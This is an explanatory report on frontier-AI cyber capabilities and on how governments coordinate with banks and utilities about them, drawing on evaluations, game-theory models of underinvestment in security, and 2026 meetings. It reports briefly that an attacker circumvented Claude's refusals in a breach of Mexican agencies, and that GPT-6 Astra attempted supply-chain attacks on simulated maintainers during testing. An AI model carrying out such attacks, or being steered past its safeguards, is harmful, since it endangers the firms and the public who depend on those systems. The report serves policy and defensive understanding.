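# How governments work with banks and other exposed industries to prepare for frontier AI risks

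## What frontier models change for banks, utilities and other exposed firms

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. During 2026, the best of them became able to find weaknesses in widely used software and write working attacks that exploit them, with little human help. A firm is exposed if an AI-enabled attack could interrupt its services, whether or not it uses AI itself. Banks, payment systems, power companies, water suppliers, hospitals and telephone networks are all exposed.

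Governments have mostly asked exposed firms to prepare rather than ordered them to. In the United States, the effort became visible in April 2026, when the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called in the heads of large banks over Claude Mythos Preview, a model that its developer, Anthropic, had judged too dangerous for general release. How much preparation is reasonable depends on what frontier models can do to a real company's systems and how quickly the company can repair its software.

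### From a flaw to an intrusion

A vulnerability is a weakness in software or its configuration that an attacker can use. Irregular, a security laboratory, tested OpenAI's newest model before the model's release in September 2026. Its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, describes a typical vulnerability, a memory error that the model found in a widely used open-source database system. Nobody had planted the error, and it was still in the latest version of the database. It was a zero-day, a vulnerability that the software's maker doesn't know about and so hasn't patched.

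A bug that crashes a program does not by itself let an attacker in, but after finding the error, GPT-6 Astra also wrote an exploit, a working method or piece of code that turns a vulnerability into an intrusion. Anyone who could reach the database server over a network could have used it to run commands on the machine and read the data there. Irregular is disclosing the flaws it found to the parties responsible. The maintainers then have to write a patch, a software change that removes the vulnerability. Every organisation that runs the database has to hear about the patch, check that it breaks nothing else, and install it. All of this has to happen within the remediation window, the time between the discovery of a vulnerability and its likely use by attackers.

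Frontier models speed up some of these steps far more than others. Attackers and defenders can both search code faster. Faster exploit writing mainly helps attackers, although defenders also use exploits to judge which flaws to fix first. Fixing has sped up too, at least where the software's maker is well organised. Monthly security fixes to the Firefox browser rose sixfold after Mythos Preview was announced, according to *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. Staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, spent two weeks using such models to search a staging copy of their own research platform. They found and fixed several real problems, including a cloud setting that would have let an attacker impersonate other users.

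Installing patches is the slow part, and a model that finds bugs does little to speed it up. *When machines attack* (Crisanto, Currat and Yong, 2026), another BIS publication, cites figures from the telecoms company Verizon's 2026 breach report. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of the vulnerabilities that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) classed as critical in 2025, down from 38% the year before. Attackers got in by exploiting vulnerabilities in 31% of breaches, making this the most common way in for the first time, and by abusing stolen credentials in 13%. The patching figure predates Mythos Preview, so the backlog existed before the models that now make it more dangerous. The Institute of International Finance, a trade body for banks, has concluded that firms should patch outside their usual maintenance hours and tolerate more planned downtime.

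Aldasoro and colleagues find that newly published critical vulnerabilities rose from about seven a day in 2018–21 to ten a day in 2022–25 and almost twenty a day after 1 April 2026. They warn against attributing the whole rise to AI, because the software industry and the number of people looking for flaws have also grown. More generally, they argue that defence costs more than attack, because a defender must protect every system all the time, whereas an attacker needs only one way in. Attackers may therefore keep an advantage even if both sides adopt the same tools at the same pace.

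### What the tests measure

Most of the public evidence comes from two kinds of test. In one, a model has to carry an attack through a whole simulated network. In the other, it is given a single known flaw and has to write an exploit for it.

AISI's main simulation, The Last Ones, imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 consecutive steps, from reconnaissance through stolen browser passwords to full control, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (AISI, April 2026) reported that Mythos Preview finished the sequence in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. No earlier model had finished it, and the next best model averaged 16 steps.

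Results improved within weeks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. Cooling Tower matters more to utilities because the attacker has to cross from ordinary office systems into the industrial controls of a simulated power plant and disrupt its cooling. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model already on general sale, finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. Some press coverage was contradictory because there were two versions of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* notes that people who saw little difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were often looking at results for the earlier version.

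These results overstate the danger to a well-run bank in some ways and understate it in another. The model starts with access to the network, nobody is defending it, and the model is not penalized for actions that would normally set off an alarm. AISI therefore claims only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems once it is inside. However, AISI capped each attempt at 100 million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes), and performance was still rising at the cap, so an attacker who could afford more tokens could go further.

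AISI also tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, down from its November 2025 estimate of every eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI does not know whether they mark a new, faster trend or a single jump, and its tasks have become too short for it to find out. Only six take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

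*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) provides the main evidence on how well models can turn a flaw into an exploit. It contains 898 real vulnerabilities: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser and 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs many of the world's servers. The model receives the code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It succeeds only if it runs unauthorized code, retrieves a hidden string as proof, and a second AI agent confirms that it used the intended flaw rather than a shortcut.

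With two hours per task, Mythos Preview produced 157 working exploits and GPT-5.5 produced 120, succeeding on about 17% and 13% of tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February, produced 15. The tests ran without the developers' safeguards against misuse and without the standard protections that make memory errors hard to exploit on real computers. Turning on the standard protections reduced success substantially but did not eliminate it. Wang and colleagues estimate that a GPT-5.5 attempt cost about $35 on average, including failures, or roughly $260 per working exploit. At that price, the model is useful to an attacker even though about 87% of its attempts fail.

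### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 as its first model at the Critical level of cyber capability, the top level in the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. A model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and write working exploits for them without human intervention. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

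The strongest evidence in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) comes from trials on real products. Staff gave the model a goal, source code and ordinary research tools, and let it run up to 64 copies of itself as helpers. Experts watched for safety but could not offer ideas. Astra had a working chain of exploits against a widely used browser after 29 hours. The experts then noticed that the browser build they had tested lacked some of the protections in the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. Astra also went from an ordinary user's rights to full control of a hardened operating-system kernel within 12 hours.

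Other results in the same document deserve less weight. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 older flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, but OpenAI suspects that the model had seen some of them in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different one and used that. On 20 flaws disclosed after its training data ends, Astra still did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. ExploitBench is also informative about patching, because the model receives the patch along with the flawed code. Attackers can likewise use a published patch to locate a flaw and exploit it at firms that have not installed the patch.

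Irregular's outside test gives a more mixed picture. Astra met 86 of 226 objectives against current software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. This seems at odds with OpenAI's browser and kernel results, but the set-ups differed (Irregular worked without internet access, for example). Outsiders cannot yet compare the targets because OpenAI has withheld the product names while the makers repair the flaws. Defenders should be a little reassured that the models have improved much faster at breaking in than at evading detection, where Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%.

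OpenAI restricts who may use the model's most advanced cyber functions. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in a test built to trick it into forbidden cyber work, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These controls give defenders more time only until a comparable model is available without them.

### Why preparation has a deadline

Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and modify it. The developer cannot monitor its users, ban them or recall the copies, and a modest amount of further training can remove the model's refusals of harmful requests. Once an open-weight model is as capable of cyberattacks as today's restricted models, defenders lose any head start the restrictions gave them.

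In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated the length of that head start. On short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at the time, matched closed models released four months earlier. On the simulated networks, it got about as far as a model almost seven months older. The lag was therefore four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The seven-month figure is less certain because it rests on few simulations.

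At this lag, open-weight models would reach skill similar to that of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, between August and November 2026, and similar to that of GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027. AISI cautions against this sort of projection because the April models were an unusually large jump, which open-weight developers may take longer to repeat. But the lag has been shrinking, so it is risky for a firm to plan around a longer one.

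Cost is unlikely to deter attackers. Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that a full attack costs $5,000–$10,000 with Mythos Preview and $50–$100 with the cheapest models. AISI estimates that a full-length attempt on its simulated network costs about $85 with the closed models Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the last did not get as far. The two sets of estimates differ too much to be more than a rough guide, but even the highest is small compared with the proceeds of a successful ransom.

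### How large is the threat?

Crisanto and colleagues summarise the sceptics' argument that an attacker also has to choose a target, keep access and avoid detection, and that the leading causes of breaches are still weak authentication and known flaws that nobody patched. On this view, frontier models make old methods easier to use, and the remedy is the security work that firms should have done anyway. Large financial institutions disagree with one another, with some seeing a possible systemic threat and others a development that their existing risk management can handle.

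Between December 2025 and February 2026, one person broke into nine Mexican government agencies and took more than 150 gigabytes of data relating to as many as 195 million people. The attacker relied on Claude Code and GPT-4.1, commercial products that predate Mythos Preview. Claude refused some requests, but the attacker found ways around this. Patching, changing passwords and dividing up the networks could have dealt with many of the weaknesses involved, which supports the sceptics' view that the basics help a great deal. But one person did work that would normally take a team, and did in hours what used to take days or weeks, so firms that have neglected the basics have less time to catch up.

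Critics have also accused Anthropic of amplifying fear to draw attention to its products. By one count, the company used the word "risk" 336 times in 2026, against 30 for OpenAI. Anthropic does have a commercial motive, which is a good reason to discount its own claims, such as its report that Mythos Preview had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. It is a much weaker reason to discount the findings of AISI, which has no model to sell and measured a large jump in both companies' models in April. There is also one real case in addition to the simulations. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an internal test, though with safeguards relaxed and a great deal of computing power.

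On balance, the evidence suggests that cheap, largely automated attacks can already compromise poorly maintained systems. Well-defended systems are safer, but nobody has publicly measured how much safer they are when a live security team is defending them.

### How one failure reaches many firms

The worry is greater when a firm is systemically important, meaning that its failure or outage would damage the wider financial system or economy. A firm can be systemically important because it is large or because many others depend on it. An outage at a small payment system, for example, can stop thousands of companies from paying wages. OpenAI's list of catastrophic scenarios for Astra includes the disruption of industrial control systems and an intrusion into international financial systems with multibillion-dollar consequences. There is little published evidence on energy and water, though,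 and Cooling Tower is one of the few tests that bear on them directly.

Even a less important firm may share software with an important one. The database flaw Irregular described affected several release lines of a widely used product, so a bank, a hospital and a water company could all have been open to the same exploit on the same day. In the International Monetary Fund note *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) regard the scale on which AI can exploit technology that many firms share as the main danger to financial stability. They worry less about new types of attack.

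A shared supplier can spread trouble in other ways. If a large cloud provider fails, its customers may fail with it, even if they patched their own machines carefully. An attacker can also tamper with a component before it reaches the firms that use it (a supply-chain attack). The security company Socket reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that Astra attempted such attacks on simulated software maintainers during an AISI evaluation.

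AI developers are now among the suppliers that exposed firms share. On 12 June 2026, a US export control directive led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from foreign users, who did not regain access until 1 July. A bank in Frankfurt or Tokyo that had built its defences around either model would have lost it for almost three weeks through no fault of its own.

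Because no firm can patch its suppliers' systems, Adrian and colleagues put much of their emphasis on limiting the "blast radius" of a breach, which is the damage it can do before someone contains it. That requires operational resilience, the ability to keep critical services running during a disruption or restore them quickly.

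## Why firms acting alone prepare too little

A bank that depends on other firms' systems gets less from its security spending than a bank that stands alone, because its own precautions don't stop problems that reach it through a partner. It therefore has less reason to spend, and when it spends too little, the other firms have less reason to spend as well. Economists worked out this logic in the early 2000s, with airlines and computer viruses in mind. Their models help predict when a government can get results just by bringing firms together, and when it must also change what firms pay or gain.

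### Two connected firms

*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) starts with an airline that screens every bag it checks in but can still lose a plane to a bag transferred from an airline that screens none. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 started in Malta and changed planes at Frankfurt and London, and neither airport inspected it.

Two firms with connected computer systems face much the same choice. Each decides whether to pay a cost c for protection. Without it, a firm has a probability p of suffering a direct attack that costs it L. Protection eliminates that risk but does not change q, the probability that an attack comes in through an unprotected partner. The firms know all these numbers, care only about expected cost and decide once. A firm loses L at most once, however many attacks reach it.

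If its partner is protected, a firm that pays for protection spends c and is safe, while a firm that doesn't pay expects to lose pL. The firm should therefore pay whenever c is less than pL.

If the partner has no protection, a firm that pays still expects to lose qL, so its total cost is c + qL. A firm that doesn't pay expects to lose pL + (1 − p)qL. The second term includes (1 − p) because an attack through the partner adds to the loss only if a direct attack hasn't already caused it. Paying is now cheaper only if c is below p(1 − q)L, which is a stricter test.

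Suppose L is 100, p is 0.2 and q is 0.4. The two thresholds are then 20 and 12. The table gives one firm's expected cost, including its spending on protection, at two prices.

| Who protects | Protection costs 15 | Protection costs 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms | 15 | 25 |
| This firm only | 55 | 65 |
| The partner only | 20 | 20 |
| Neither firm | 52 | 52 |

At a price of 15, each firm does best by doing whatever the other does. If both have protection, dropping it would raise a firm's cost from 15 to 20. If neither has it, buying it alone would raise a firm's cost from 52 to 55. Both situations are stable, but both firms are far better off when both have protection. Economists call this a coordination problem, and the firms can solve it by meeting and promising each other to buy protection. The promises don't have to be very believable, because with these numbers a firm does better to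 pay once it thinks there is more than a 37.5% chance that the other will pay too.

When protection costs 25, a firm is better off without it whatever its partner does. Its expected cost is 20 rather than 25 if the partner has protection, and 52 rather than 65 if the partner does not. Both firms therefore go without and expect to lose 52 each, when they could have paid 25 each. Game theorists call this kind of free-riding a prisoner's dilemma. Meeting to agree on protection is not enough, because each firm could sincerely agree that everyone should protect themselves and still gain by breaking its word.

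Wharton Magazine's *At Risk*, a plain-language account of the model, says that once every airline screens its bags, none has an incentive to stop. That is true if screening costs 15, but at 25 airlines would still have an incentive to stop, so an agreement to screen would need continual enforcement.

### What can change the outcome

Fines and subsidies work by changing the price. If protection costs 25, a fine above 13 would make every firm pay for protection regardless of what its partner did. A fine between 5 and 13 would be too small to make a firm go first, but large enough to stop it from dropping out once its partner had paid. A modest fine can therefore turn free-riding into a coordination problem, which firms can solve by meeting. A subsidy has the same effect, but the government has to pay it, whereas it never collects a fine that works.

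Firms' beliefs about the threat also affect whether they prepare. If firms learn that AI has raised the chance of a direct attack from 0.2 to 0.3, the thresholds rise to 30 and 18. A firm would then pay 15 unprompted, and at a price of 25 firms would face only a coordination problem. A briefing on what frontier models can do may therefore lead firms to prepare even if nobody makes a promise. However, AI probably also makes it easier for an attack to spread from one firm to another. If q also rose, from 0.4 to 0.6, the lower threshold would fall back to 12, and firms would again hesitate to pay 15 on their own.

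Making firms liable for the damage they pass on could also encourage them to prevent it, but Kunreuther and Heal point out that it can be slow and expensive to establish where a loss began. Investigators needed months of forensic work to trace the Lockerbie bomb. Insurance also falls short, because a firm's insurer normally covers its losses whoever caused them, so a careless partner's premium doesn't reflect the harm it does to others. Industry associations look more promising because they can set a security standard, and their members can refuse to do business with firms that don't meet it.

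The gap between the two thresholds exists only under the assumption that a firm suffers the loss at most once, which is the source of the title of Heal and Kunreuther's *You Only Die Once* (2003). This assumption is more doubtful than the others. It fits an attack that shuts down a bank's payments for a week better than it fits a run of ordinary breaches. If a second attack cost another 100, protection would save a firm 20 whatever its partner did, so the coordination problem would disappear but free-riding would remain.

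### When many firms are connected

Kunreuther and Heal assume that q is no larger than p in a computer network, because a partner can usually pass on only an infection it has caught itself. (q could be larger where attackers mainly use the partner as a way in, as in a supply-chain attack.) Setting q at 0.2 raises the lower threshold in the example from 12 to 16. A firm with one unprotected partner would then pay 15 without being asked.

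Most firms have more than one partner, though, and each unprotected partner multiplies the lower threshold by another (1 − q). It drops to 12.8 with two unprotected partners, 6.6 with five and 2.1 with ten, and approaches zero as the number grows. The upper threshold stays at 20, because partners add no risk if they are all protected. The range of prices at which firms wait for one another therefore becomes very wide. Airlines have less of this problem, because a bomb explodes on only one plane, while a virus can damage every machine it reaches.

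A government may not have to persuade every firm. In a group of ten identical firms facing a price of 15, once eight have committed to paying, the ninth will find it worthwhile to pay, and then so will the tenth. Eight out of ten is still a lot to persuade, but real firms aren't identical, and a few large banks or cloud providers may account for most of the risk that the others face. Heal and Kunreuther's more general paper, also called *Interdependent Security*, describes the smallest group of firms whose commitment would lead all the others to follow, and shows that this group is also the cheapest to win over. This is probably the best theoretical case for starting with the heads of the largest banks, although it depends on whether most of the smaller firms' risk comes from those banks.

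Large firms can do much less in systems whose reliability depends on whoever makes the least effort. The economist Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, calls these "weakest link" cases and separates them from cases in which reliability depends on everyone's combined effort. If attackers can reach a whole payment network through its most careless member, a large bank gains nothing by being more careful than that member. Effort therefore falls to the level that suits the firm with the least to lose or the highest costs. Praising or pressing the leading firms is then a waste of time, and a government would do better to help the weakest one directly.

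Finding flaws in shared software is closer to the opposite case, because one good effort can be enough. If one bank finds and reports a zero-day in a database that hundreds of firms use, the maker can write a patch for all of them. Each firm may therefore wait for another to do the searching.

### Why firms keep what they know to themselves

Security spending also produces knowledge, such as which attacks a firm has seen and what stopped them. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models two firms that each choose how much to spend on security and how much of the resulting knowledge to share. In the simplest version, each dollar's worth of shared knowledge a firm receives replaces a dollar of its own spending.

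Suppose that each of two firms would spend 10 on its own. If each shares half of what it learns, each needs to spend only 6.67 to stay as safe as before, because it receives the equivalent of 3.33 from the other. If one firm then stops sharing, its partner goes back to spending 10. The partner still shares half of what it learns, so the first firm can cut its own spending to 5, saving another 1.67. The partner has the same incentive, and if both stop sharing, each spends 10 again. Gordon and colleagues conclude that firms left to choose will share nothing, even though both would be better off if they had to share everything.

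The model's assumptions favor sharing, which makes this result more worrying. In the model, firms face no embarrassment or lawsuits for admitting to a breach, and none profits from a rival's misfortune. A firm withholds information only because a less informed partner spends more on security, and it hopes to benefit from that spending.

Forcing firms to share information would lower their costs without necessarily making them safer. In one numerical example, a firm that receives its partner's information cuts its own spending from 1.70 to 1.56, and its chance of a breach rises slightly, from 0.185% to 0.194%. The saving is worth more to the firm than the extra risk, but a bank's customers might not accept that trade-off.

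*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) reaches a more hopeful conclusion, using a model in which better security and more sharing increase customer demand for the firms' products. As a result, when one firm shares or invests more, the other does too. The benefits are greater for larger firms and in more competitive industries. Firms also share more if they join the sharing arrangement one after another, because the first to join commits itself publicly. However, part of the gain comes from weaker price competition, which raises the firms' profits but does not clearly benefit anyone else.

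The better model for banking depends on whether customers can judge a bank's security. They notice a long outage or a stolen account, but they can hardly see how many attacks a bank has reported to its rivals, which suggests that the more pessimistic model fits routine sharing better. Gal-Or and Ghose also recognise that shared information can leak. In January 2003 a security company, Next Generation Software Services, cut ties with CERT, a government-sponsored reporting centre, after claiming that CERT had passed details of vulnerabilities to the company's potential competitors.

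The evidence on actual behaviour is old and thin. Gordon and colleagues cite a 2002 survey in which about 48% of respondents said their company notified nobody after a security incident. Fewer than 10% notified an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC), a member body through which firms in one sector share information about threats. These figures fit the prediction that firms will hold back, but they don't show that free-riding was the reason, since firms could also have stayed silent for fear of legal trouble.

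Research on car theft provides better evidence of underinvestment. Kunreuther and Heal cite a 1998 study by Ayres and Levitt of LoJack, a hidden device for recovering stolen cars. Thieves can't tell which cars have it, so it deters them from stealing any car in the area. In high-crime areas, an additional device benefited society by up to 15 times its cost, but the buyer received less than a tenth of the total benefit. This is good evidence that people buy too little of a protection that mostly helps others, though it doesn't measure how much banks underspend.

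### What the models leave out

These firms all decide once, or at most in one short sequence, while real banks deal with one another for years. In the sharing example, a firm that stops sharing saves 1.67 in the first year. If its partner responds by stopping for good, the firm then pays 3.33 more each year than if both had kept sharing. The firm should therefore keep sharing unless it cares very little about the future.

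That only works if the partner can tell that information is missing, and attacks are easy to hide. *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Incentives and Barriers*, a paper hosted by MIT, finds that firms have more reason to keep sharing information when it flows both ways and is useful enough to act on. A simulation in *Cooperation and Free Riding in Cyber Security Information-Sharing Programs* suggests that free-riding makes a programme less stable and less useful in its early years, but that the programme can succeed later as members see savings. So a programme that looks disappointing after six months might still be worth keeping.

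Supervisors also change firms' incentives. A bank that ignores a request from the authority that examines it may expect closer inspection or a more difficult conversation when it next needs approval for something. This prospect acts like the modest fine in the example above, even if no law requires the bank to comply. Water companies and hospitals that have no comparable supervisor risk less by ignoring a request.

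Attackers also choose their targets. A burglar who sees an alarm on one house may go next door, so each new alarm gives the remaining neighbours more reason to buy one. If cyber attackers similarly look for the weakest bank, one bank's precautions give the others more reason to prepare, the opposite of what happens in the model of connected firms. Firms might even spend too much on being slightly safer than their rivals. The burglar comparison probably becomes less apt as attacks get cheaper. Burglars choose because they can't rob every house, but at the prices Aldasoro and colleagues estimate, an attacker can afford to try a great many firms.

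Finally, the basic model treats q as outside a firm's control. Kunreuther and Heal mention that one airline, El Al, did screen bags transferred from other carriers. A bank can do something similar by dividing up its network and checking every connection, including those from trusted partners. These controls limit how far a breach can spread and make the bank less dependent on its partners' security. Adrian and colleagues warn that they can be costly and difficult to put in place, so a meeting may not be enough to persuade a firm to adopt them.

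### Do large banks need persuading?

Adrian and colleagues argue that public intervention is necessary because private incentives may not produce the level of cybersecurity that is best for society. They cite earlier research for this general claim but do not estimate the size of the shortfall. Their concern about shared technology helps explain why firms would spend too little. A bank deciding how much to spend has little reason to count the damage that a flaw in that technology does to other institutions or the wider economy.

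Large banks already spend heavily on security in their own interest. They could lose customers in a long outage, and Gordon and colleagues cite evidence that some breaches reduce a firm's market value. In the model, L may be so large for these banks that many precautions are worth buying whatever anyone else does. This seems right for basic measures such as strong authentication and prompt patching of the most important systems, and it is a good reason not to assume that every bank is negligent.

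But a large budget doesn't show that a bank spends enough, because the bank may still leave necessary work undone. It also doesn't show whether the small software supplier that the bank depends on spends enough. A supplier that would lose 10 rather than 100 in an outage won't pay more than 2 for protection, even if the outage would cost its customers many times that.

Even banks that cooperated perfectly with one another would prepare too little, because they don't bear the public's losses from an outage. Suppose that protection in the original example costs 60 per bank. Without it, each of the two banks expects to lose 52, so going unprotected is better for their shareholders. Now suppose that an outage at either bank also costs the public 50. Each unprotected bank has a 52% chance of an outage, so the expected public loss is 26 per bank, which brings the total expected loss to 78 per bank.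 Protection is now worth buying for society as a whole, but neither bank has any reason to propose it.

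## Emergency meetings, standing groups and joint exercises

In 2026 governments brought exposed firms together by calling bank chiefs to emergency meetings, relying on groups that meet regularly, and running exercises in which participants acted out an attack.

| | Emergency meeting | Standing group | Joint exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who calls it | A finance minister or central bank governor | A supervisor or central bank, often with a trade body | A cyber agency, a supervisor or several authorities together |
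| Who attends | Heads of a few large firms | Senior risk, operations and security staff | Authorities, and often firms |
| What happens | Officials describe a threat | Members compare notes and write guidance | Participants respond to an invented attack |
| What should follow | Each firm checks its own defences | Firms adopt the guidance | Participants repair the plans that failed |
| Where it tends to fail | Nobody records promises or checks on them | Firms outside the group, or short of money, don't act | The scenario misses the real danger, or the lessons stay private |

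### The Treasury meeting of 7 April

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on Tuesday 7 April 2026. The same day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell gathered the heads of some of the largest US banks at the Treasury in Washington. According to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026), they wanted to make sure that the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions. Every bank invited was systemically important. The meeting could be arranged at short notice because many of the chief executives were already in town for the Financial Services Forum, an advocacy group for the biggest lenders.

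Most of this comes from anonymous sources. The main on-the-record source is Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026), a reprinted Reuters report, quotes him as telling Fox News that Bessent had brought the bankers to the Treasury, along with Powell, and gone through the cyber risks.

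No official has confirmed the guest list. According to Bloomberg's sources, officials summoned Jane Fraser of Citigroup, Ted Pick of Morgan Stanley, Brian Moynihan of Bank of America, Charlie Scharf of Wells Fargo and David Solomon of Goldman Sachs. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that all five attended. They very probably did, but their banks declined to comment. Bloomberg and Reuters both cited unnamed sources saying that Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, was unable to attend. JPMorgan may have needed the briefing least, because it was already one of the few companies to which Anthropic had given the model.

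Powell's presence mattered because the administration was fighting Anthropic in court. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk, Anthropic had challenged the label, and a federal appeals court had declined that same week to suspend it temporarily. A bank chief who heard about Mythos from the Treasury alone might have seen the warning as part of that dispute. Some of Bloomberg's sources said Powell's participation showed that the concern was about the financial system. This is plausible, although the Fed declined to comment. The Fed's examiners also inspect the banks, which makes an invitation from its chair hard to refuse.

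Hassett also said that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release until officials had "figured everything out", which would give the government a say in when the model came out. His claim deserves some caution because Anthropic had spoken publicly only of discussing the model's capabilities with officials, and had presented the limited release as its own decision. A source told Reuters that the company had briefed senior officials and industry figures before the release, which fits either account.

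Bloomberg and Reuters describe the meeting as a briefing, and neither reports that any bank promised anything. A briefing can change what a bank believes about the threat, but it does little about free-riding.

### Ottawa and London

Canada's authorities met the country's large banks three days later, on Friday 10 April. A finance ministry spokesperson confirmed the meeting to Reuters and said AI and Anthropic's new model were among the topics. According to Narcity's *World must grapple with AI risks*, the discussion took place in the Bank of Canada's existing financial sector resiliency group, which included the finance department and the major banks.

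Canadian officials were also more open about what they didn't know. A week after the meeting, Lord (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Mythos shows need to 'come to grips' with AI risks* that the central bank's governor, Tiff Macklem, had acknowledged that nobody yet understood the full implications of Mythos. Macklem expected a series of such advances and wanted firms and regulators to plan for them. The finance minister, François-Philippe Champagne, called Mythos a "test case" for how governments handle new technology.

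In Britain, the Bank of England raised the matter with the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG), through which authorities and financial firms plan for disruption. The group met on 22 April and said in a statement that the industry was "prepared" for frontier AI, according to Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026).

That was an odd announcement, and later events make it look premature. Only days before it, the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, had called Mythos "a very serious challenge for all of us". In May the Bank, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) jointly asked firms to do more about governance, software flaws, suppliers, network protection and recovery. An FCA review of several firms then found that the discovery of flaws was speeding up faster than firms' ability to respond, as Crisanto and colleagues report. The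 group that made the statement also included some of the firms it was vouching for. Still, "prepared" might have meant only that firms had plans and knew whom to call, and a central bank has good reason not to frighten depositors.

Canada and Britain used existing groups, which gave them one advantage over the United States. Officials can acknowledge a regular meeting without causing alarm because it doesn't look like an emergency. The US meeting reached chief executives faster, but it became public through leaks.

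### Standing groups in finance

The Bank of England and UK Finance, the banks' trade body, co-chair CMORG. Its members are mostly chief risk officers and chief operating officers. According to Crisanto and colleagues, it aims to include at least four wholesale banks, four retail banks, four financial market infrastructures (firms such as payment systems and clearing houses) and two insurers. The Bank, the Treasury, the FCA and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also sit on it. Taking part and following its advice are both voluntary.

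The group had worked on AI before Mythos. Its AI Taskforce published a review of guidance on generative AI in May 2025, as FS-ISAC's *CMORG AI Taskforce Publishes AI Guidance* (2025) records. This earlier work probably helped it move quickly a year later, when it held a webinar on frontier AI on 14 May 2026 and had published guidance by 4 June, within two months of Anthropic's announcement.

A&O Shearman's *CMORG guidance on frontier AI and cyber resilience* (2026) picks out the warning that firms may have to fix flaws in days rather than weeks. Crisanto and colleagues add that CMORG expects some fixes to take only hours. Much of the advice is about removing the delays that would make this impossible. Financial Institutions News' *Operational resilience group publishes frontier AI guidance* (2026) lists the main points, and several concern decisions that a firm should take before an attack:

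- The board should settle how much service interruption it will accept for the sake of a quick fix, so that nobody has to argue about it at midnight.
- Technical staff should agree on an emergency route for urgent patches, and on other protections for systems they can't patch immediately.
- Firms should look into automating the first steps of containing an attack, and should design their own AI agents to fail safely.
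- They should treat any AI system they use as though it had privileged access to the network.
- They should plan with others for large-scale patching across connected systems.

A competent security team could have written most of this list without CMORG. A standing group is probably most useful for the last point. If fifty firms have to take connected payment systems offline to repair the same database, somebody has to decide the order, and no single bank can do that.

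CMORG's guidance also has more weight than its voluntary status suggests. In the joint statement of May 2026, the FCA, the Bank and the Treasury told firms to keep up with CMORG's publications and said they would talk to industry through the group. Although they added that the statement was not meant to create new expectations, a bank could reasonably suspect that its supervisor would ask whether it had read the guidance.

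Authorities elsewhere in Asia and the Pacific built similar groups after April, and Crisanto and colleagues describe four of them:

| Place | Who takes part | Purpose or output |
|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | The Monetary Authority's task force of public and private experts | Exchanging threat intelligence quickly and coordinating responses |
| Singapore | The Monetary Authority and the Association of Banks | Sharing ways to use AI in defence and writing guidance on AI-enabled attacks |
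| Japan | Financial firms, technology firms, government agencies and the central bank | A shared understanding of the threat |
| Australia | The prudential and securities supervisors, with industry | Roundtables, then published findings with a checklist for boards and executives |

Two of these have a public record. Japan's finance minister announced the first meeting at a press conference and called for faster patching. The Financial Services Agency and the Bank of Japan then sent financial institutions a joint formal request for short-term measures. In Australia, the two supervisors used their roundtables to discuss risks that firms share, such as dependence on the same suppliers. In August 2026 they published what they had learned, with a checklist that small lenders not invited to the roundtables could also use.

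The public record so far describes the purpose of the Hong Kong and Singapore task forces, but it doesn't include any attack that members stopped or any flaw that they fixed sooner because of a warning. The groups may still be active, since a good warning may never become public, but outsiders can't judge their work from this record.

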